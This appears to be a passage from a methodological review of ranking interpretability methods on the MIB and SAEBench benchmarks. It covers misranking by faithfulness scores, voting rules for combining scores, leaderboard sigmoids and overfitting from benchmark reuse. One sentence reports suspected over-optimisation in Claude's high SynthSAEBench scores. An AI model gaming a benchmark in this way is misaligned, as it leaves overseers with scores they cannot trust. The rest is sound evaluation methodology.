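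The columns for other prompts are the most relevant to MIB, whose counterfactuals are also real inputs. In those columns, the misranked circuits were worse by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average in the pretrained models. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is one prompt, so many of these cases could be chance differences between two samples. The rate was similar, at 16.4%, when faithfulness was measured as it is in MIB, by the difference between the scores for right and wrong answers.

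Chance doesn't explain all the misrankings. Geng and colleagues picked 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, with an average gap of 3.4 points. They suspected that the replaced activations had disrupted the better circuit, so they restored some of the original activations outside both circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration put the better circuit ahead on both sets. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would help to know how often it also reverses correctly ranked pairs.

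Faithfulness did much better when circuits were compared with a known one. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues altered the ten built-in circuits by swapping some of their edges for others. When ablation used activations from other prompts, a worse altered circuit scored higher on faithfulness than the original in 50 of 1,769 pairs (3%), with a median loss of 0.1 points. With zero ablation, this happened in 30% of pairs, with a median loss of 7 points. This supports MIB's decision to avoid zero ablation. However, some of the altered circuits had lost three-quarters of their original edges, so many of the comparisons were easy.

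### Are the test circuits too small and artificial?

Misranking does not seem to be limited to artificial models. It was more common in the pretrained models (18% of pairs) than in the models with built-in circuits (9%). Ties may account for some of that difference, because EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the full model almost 100% of the time on every built-in task, and faithfulness cannot misrank two circuits that are equally good.

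The objection about model size is stronger. Three of the four tasks with pretrained models use GPT-2 small, and the fourth uses a four-layer model without MLP blocks. MIB includes models with up to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown how often faithfulness misranks circuits in models that large.

Artificial models are a bigger problem when ranking methods, because a method that clearly wins on them may only tie on pretrained models. Ranked by average agreement with the full model, EAP-IG came first on all ten tasks with built-in circuits but on only one of the four tasks with pretrained models. Edge-SP came first on two of the others and ACDC on one. Averaged over those four tasks, EAP-IG and ACDC tied at about 79%.

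The misranking rates don't show that the order of methods changes, because every pair came from a single method. Errors in ranking nearly equal circuits should partly cancel when averaged over many circuits, and they are unlikely to close a gap as wide as the one between EAP-IG-inputs and a random circuit. They matter more for the small CMD differences among the leading methods. Someone claiming that one of those methods beats another should also report how often each method's circuits give the full model's answer on new prompts, and check that the same method is ahead.

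## Combining scores and reporting a ranking

MIB gives a circuit-discovery method up to 11 CMD scores, and SAEBench gives an SAE eight scores of different kinds. A single ranking requires a rule for combining these scores, and the choice of rule can change the winner even when the scores stay the same. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as an election in which each task is a voter and each method is a candidate.

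### What each rule assumes

- The mean assumes that a point is worth the same on every task, so a gain of 0.1 on one task makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another. One extreme score can outweigh many small differences.
- The median takes the middle score. It is insensitive to outliers, so a method can fail badly on almost half the tasks without any penalty.
- Mean rank orders the methods on each task and averages their places, which gives the same result as the Borda count in voting. It needs no common scale, but it treats every step between places as equally large.
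- Number of wins counts the tasks on which a method comes first. It ignores everything below first place.
- Pairwise majority compares two methods at a time, and the one with the better score on more tasks beats the other. A method that beats every rival is called the Condorcet winner.
- The undominated set leaves out any method that some rival beats on every score. It needs no weights or common scale, but it may leave many methods in no particular order.

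SAEBench's metrics show why the mean's assumption about scale matters. Among the SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 65k latents and an L0 near 80, Matryoshka's mean over six metrics is 0.08 higher than BatchTopK's. Absorption and SCR supply 83% of that lead. Loss recovered has almost no influence, because the two SAEs differ on it by only 0.003. Absorption matters so much more than reconstruction because its scores are more spread out, not because anyone decided it should.

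Outliers cause a similar problem on the Atari games. Dehghani and colleagues explain that a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean because programs score orders of magnitude higher on them than people do. Researchers increasingly report the median instead. The geometric mean is another common remedy for differences in scale, but it fails on CMD, where one score of 0.00 makes the result zero.

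Rules based on ranks avoid these problems, but adding new methods can change the order of two existing ones. Suppose method A beats method B on two of three tasks, so A has the better mean rank. Two new methods are then added. Both score below A and B on the tasks A won, and between them on the task B won. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B moves ahead even though neither method's scores have changed. Rofin and colleagues added systems to the SuperGLUE leaderboard one at a time and found that such changes in order happened about five times per run of 20 additions under the Borda count, and never under the mean.

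In a pairwise majority vote, the result for two methods doesn't depend on which other methods are compared. But there may be no overall winner, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. One common solution, the Copeland rule, ranks each method by the number of other methods it beats minus the number that beat it.

The choice of rule matters more on some leaderboards than on others. Rofin and colleagues found that all the rules they compared picked the same winner among the 30 systems on GLUE, but three of the seven alternatives to the mean picked a different winner among the 22 on SuperGLUE. Lower places changed more, and the human baseline on GLUE rose by up to 13 places. The very low correlations that the paper reports between complete rankings are hard to believe. It gives 0.24 for Borda and the mean on SuperGLUE, but in the same table those two rankings share their top five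 and bottom seven systems, so their Kendall correlation must be at least 0.34.

### The mean against the majority on MIB

Plain EAP and its two integrated-gradients forms can each rank first on MIB's CMD scores, depending on which reasonable rule is used to combine them. The table covers all 11 cells. Lower is better except in the rows for wins and rivals beaten.

| Rule | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
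|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| Median | 0.07 | **0.04** | **0.04** |
| Mean rank | 2.14 | 2.00 | **1.86** |
| Wins (ties shared) | 3.5 | 3.0 | **4.5** |
| Rivals beaten by majority | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Worst cell | **0.18** | 0.22 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG-activations has the worst mean of the three methods, but it is the Condorcet winner because it wins more cells than it loses against each of the other two. It beats EAP-IG-inputs in four cells, loses in three and ties in four. It beats EAP in five cells, loses in three and ties in three.

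Two scores explain why the mean and the majority vote differ. On Llama, EAP-IG-activations has a worse CMD than EAP-IG-inputs on both ARC's easy questions (0.30 against 0.11) and its challenge questions (0.37 against 0.22). Those two losses total 0.34, while EAP-IG-activations is ahead by a total of only 0.05 over the other nine cells. The two losses outweigh that lead in the mean, but they count as only two votes out of seven in a majority vote.

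The 4-to-3 majority for EAP-IG-activations is weak evidence. Seven untied comparisons can't split more evenly, and three of the four wins are by 0.01, the smallest difference the published decimals can show. If a difference of 0.01 counts as a tie, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP-IG-activations by 2 to 1 and EAP by 3 to 2, so it becomes the Condorcet winner.

Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar safeguard of grouping scores into bins one percentage point wide before ranking them. For SAEBench, a researcher could use Chanin's estimates of the smallest reliable differences and count anything smaller as a tie.

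The mean is the better rule for someone who needs a method that rarely fails badly, because it reflects how large the failures on ARC are. The majority suits someone who expects to work on many different tasks and only cares which method is more often closer to the model. EAP is a sensible choice for someone who wants to limit the worst case. The most accurate summary of these 33 scores is the undominated set, which contains all three methods but excludes the random circuit, because the random circuit does worse than EAP-IG-inputs in every cell.

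Changing the cells' weights affects the ranking less than changing the rule for combining scores. Rofin and colleagues suggest giving each group of related tasks the same total weight, which a researcher could do to stop Llama's five cells from dominating the average. EAP-IG-inputs keeps the best mean if each of the four tasks counts equally (0.060, against 0.066 for EAP and 0.085 for EAP-IG-activations), and also if each language model counts equally.

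### MIB's leaderboard score

MIB's public leaderboard ranks entries by an average taken after a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kx))

Here k sets how steep the curve is. CPR, which has no upper limit, is the clearest example of why such a function is useful. With k = 1, CPR scores of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.2 become 0.73, 0.88 and 0.96. The step from 1.0 to 2.0 adds about twice as much as the larger step from 2.0 to 3.2, so one enormous score can't put a method at the top of the ranking by itself.

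Applying a sigmoid to each score before averaging can reverse a ranking. A method with CPR scores of 1.0 and 3.2 has a higher plain mean than one that scores 1.9 twice (2.1 against 1.9). With the sigmoid, the more consistent method has the higher mean (0.87 against 0.85).

A gentle curve has little effect on CMD because scores between 0 and 0.4 lie on an almost straight part of it. With k = 10, EAP-IG-inputs still has the best average over the 11 cells. The steeper curve at k = 20 compresses the two bad ARC scores for EAP-IG-activations so much that this method moves into first place, at 0.731 against 0.737 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.775 for EAP. Choosing the constants in the curve therefore means deciding how much a large failure should count. Anyone who quotes a leaderboard position should also give the scores for the separate cells.

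### Choosing an SAE without an overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's eight metrics into a single score. That is a good policy for a benchmark with many users, but a researcher who wants to train one SAE still has to decide how to weigh the metrics against each other.

One way to choose an SAE without inventing weights for the metrics is to pick the metric closest to the intended use, set a minimum for the others, and take the SAE that does best on the chosen metric among those that pass. SAEBench's unlearning test works like this, since it counts only the settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

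In Bussmann and colleagues' results, the choice of SAE depends on the minimum. Their Matryoshka SAE has far less absorption than their BatchTopK SAE but explains slightly less of the variance in activations (70% against 72%). A user who wants little absorption and needs at least 68% of the variance should choose Matryoshka. If the user needs 71%, only BatchTopK qualifies. Readers can see the minimum and disagree with it, whereas a weight used in an average is much harder to question. But a small change in the minimum can reverse the choice, so it helps to report how close each SAE came to it.

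### Why the rule should be fixed beforehand

The strongest evidence on the combined effect of these choices comes from medical statistics. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer survival on 18 datasets. They varied which datasets to include (nine options), the performance measure (two), how to fill in missing scores (four) and how to combine scores across datasets (the mean, median, mean rank or number of wins).

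Of the 13 methods, eight came first under at least one of the 288 combinations, and another four came second at least once. Some methods ranked in the top two much more often than others, and a reference method that uses only ordinary clinical data did so in about half of the combinations.

No honest researcher would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more realistic process. They took one method, went through the four choices in turn and kept whichever option gave that method the best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank under any combination this way, and all but two of the 13 needed no more than two changes. A researcher could make two such changes for reasons that seemed sound at the time.

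The performance measure and the datasets generally affected the ranking more than the combining rule did, but the largest shift from any single change came from replacing the mean with the median. Anyone reporting an SAE or circuit ranking should therefore choose the tasks and metrics first, and still write down the combining rule before seeing any scores.

### A procedure for reporting a ranking

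The steps below are for a claim that one SAE architecture beats another.

1. State the intended use and the metric that represents it.
2. Fix the other metrics, the language models, the combining rule and the treatment of ties and missing scores.
3. Train both architectures at several matched L0 values, giving each the same amount of tuning.
4. Train partly random versions of the new SAE and report how far it beats them.
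5. Repeat training with new seeds at the L0 where the two architectures are closest.
6. Recompute the ranking for every subset of the metrics or tasks.
7. Report how often each method wins, next to the separate scores.

Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. The table gives rough compute estimates based on this figure for one width and one layer of one language model, with three L0 values, one set of random baselines and four training runs of each architecture at the closest L0.

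| Step | Extra SAEs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and fix the choices | 0 | 0 |
| Match sparsity | 6 | 72 |
| Add random baselines | 3 | 36 |
| Repeat seeds | 6 | 72 |
| Recompute subsets and count wins | 0 | close to 0 |
| Total | 15 | 180 |

Running SAEBench on all 15 would add 15 to 30 hours. Repeating the random baselines with four seeds would take another 108 GPU-hours. A group without enough compute for all of this should keep the steps that need no extra compute and make a narrower claim. A single comparison at one L0 with a stated purpose is still useful.

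For circuit-discovery methods, matching sparsity means comparing circuits of equal size, which MIB already does, and the random circuit serves as the baseline. New prompt samples replace new training seeds. Each sample requires another run of the search, which takes little compute for gradient-based methods but a lot for exact edge patching.

Eight metrics have 255 non-empty subsets and 11 cells have 2,047, so a computer can recompute the ranking for every subset in a moment. SAEBench's metrics have different scales, so the researcher should count wins or pairwise majorities rather than average them. The next table shows the result for MIB's three methods, using CMD, over the 15 benchmarks that can be formed from its four tasks.

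| Rule | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | No single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mean | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Beats both rivals by majority | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best mean on the full benchmark but wins a majority vote on none of the 15 subsets. A reader who saw only its first place would not know how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining scores. The number of subsets a method wins is not a probability, because the subsets share tasks and nobody chooses among them at random. A user who works on one kind of task should look at the scores for that task.

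### How the procedure compares with published checklists

Three of the papers on benchmark reliability offer checklists of their own, and each covers a different part of the problem.

Korznikov and colleagues build their checklist around the partly random baselines, and recommend using several seeds where feasible and not giving a single pass or fail. Of the three, this checklist is the most useful for testing a claim that an SAE has learned meaningful latents. But it compares a new SAE only with partly random versions of itself, so it gives no guidance on ranking that SAE against other SAEs.

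van der Ben and colleagues concentrate on automated interpretability. Their reporting checklist asks for the text collection, the way example passages were chosen, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. Reporting these details costs nothing. Their separate stability check requires the researcher to repeat the scoring, usually with new draws of passages, so its cost grows with the number of repeats.

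A score passes the check if stable differences between latents account for at least half of its variance, and if the highest-scoring latents in two runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. All four scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested fail the variance requirement on both language models when the draw changes. Stable differences accounted for the largest share of variance, 35%, in fuzzing scores on Pythia-160M.

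This test is too strict for comparing architectures, because an SAE's average score can be stable even when its latents' individual scores are not. The researcher should instead repeat the draws for both SAEs and check whether the same one has the higher average each time.

Dehghani and colleagues give reviewers a checklist of nine questions. These include whether the reviewer has a reason for demanding a particular benchmark beyond its being standard, whether the gain comes from the new idea or from unrelated tricks, whether there are results from several seeds or data splits, and whether the extra experiments the reviewer wants are affordable. The question about affordability is a useful check on the procedure above, since requiring every SAE paper to use 180 GPU-hours per setting would favour well-funded groups.

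None of the three checklists includes naming a combining rule in advance or recomputing the ranking over subsets. These steps are among the easiest, and they address the benchmark lottery most directly.

### Reusing the same benchmark

Even a carefully reported ranking becomes less informative if researchers keep designing methods for the same tests. Dehghani and colleagues cite a theoretical result about designers who have seen how earlier methods scored on a test set of N examples. A deliberate attack can then raise the i-th method's measured accuracy by an amount that grows like √(i/N), with no real improvement. For the eighth method, √(i/N) is 0.09 on a test set of 1,000 examples, the size of MIB's set for indirect object identification, and 0.40 on the 50 questions in an MCQA set. These figures leave out a constant and describe a worst case. In practice, a study of Kaggle's machine-learning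 competitions found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification contests.

MIB's private test set gives some protection because entrants can't inspect its examples, but a method can still rank well because it happens to suit MIB's tasks. The private set has new sentences about people giving things to each other, but it still tests indirect object identification. A method that exploits something peculiar to that task could score higher on both the public and private sets, and the private score would look like confirmation that the method is better in general. Arad and colleagues say the leaderboard will stay open to new entries, so the number of attempts on the same four tasks will keep growing.

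Researchers have tuned circuit methods to MIB's scores. Mondorf and colleagues tuned their edge-pruning settings directly on CMD and CPR, and tried several ways of merging edge scores, including the average, the minimum and the maximum. Nikankin and colleagues developed their edge-selection rules on MIB's tasks. Such tuning is expected in a contest, and the hybrid ensemble's gain in CPR held up on the private set. Overfitting to particular examples is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't show whether the gain would appear on a fifth task.

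The evidence of over-optimisation is less direct for SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to fix absorption, one of SAEBench's metrics, but other researchers had already described absorption as a defect, and the design's lead on absorption and SCR also appears on Qwen3-8B. The clearest case of suspected over-optimisation is Claude's high scores on SynthSAEBench.

Nobody seems to have rebuilt MIB or SAEBench with new tasks and rescored the leading methods, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet with new images. Researchers can run a smaller version of that test by tuning a method on three of MIB's tasks and reporting its score on the fourth, leaving out each task in turn. If the method still leads on the tasks left out, its lead is less likely to come from fitting to the tasks it was tuned on.

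The way a benchmark combines its scores also affects what people work on. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who sets the weights and a developer who then decides where to spend effort. If the items are unrelated to each other, the best weight for each one is

weight = xw / (x + rs)

where w is how much society values progress on the item, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in its score and r is the developer's aversion to risk. Suppose two items are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, with w, x and r all equal to 1. An item with a noise of 0.25 should get a weight of 0.8, and an item with a noise of 3 should get 0.25. Equal weights would encourage developers to spend effort on a score that barely reflects it.

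Haupt and colleagues apply the model to tests of language models, but the tuning by Mondorf and colleagues is a small example of the same effect, because their combined objective favoured CPR and CPR is where their method improved. The model doesn't determine the value w, which depends on what someone decides an SAE or a circuit is for. Two people with different purposes could therefore apply the formula correctly and get different rankings.
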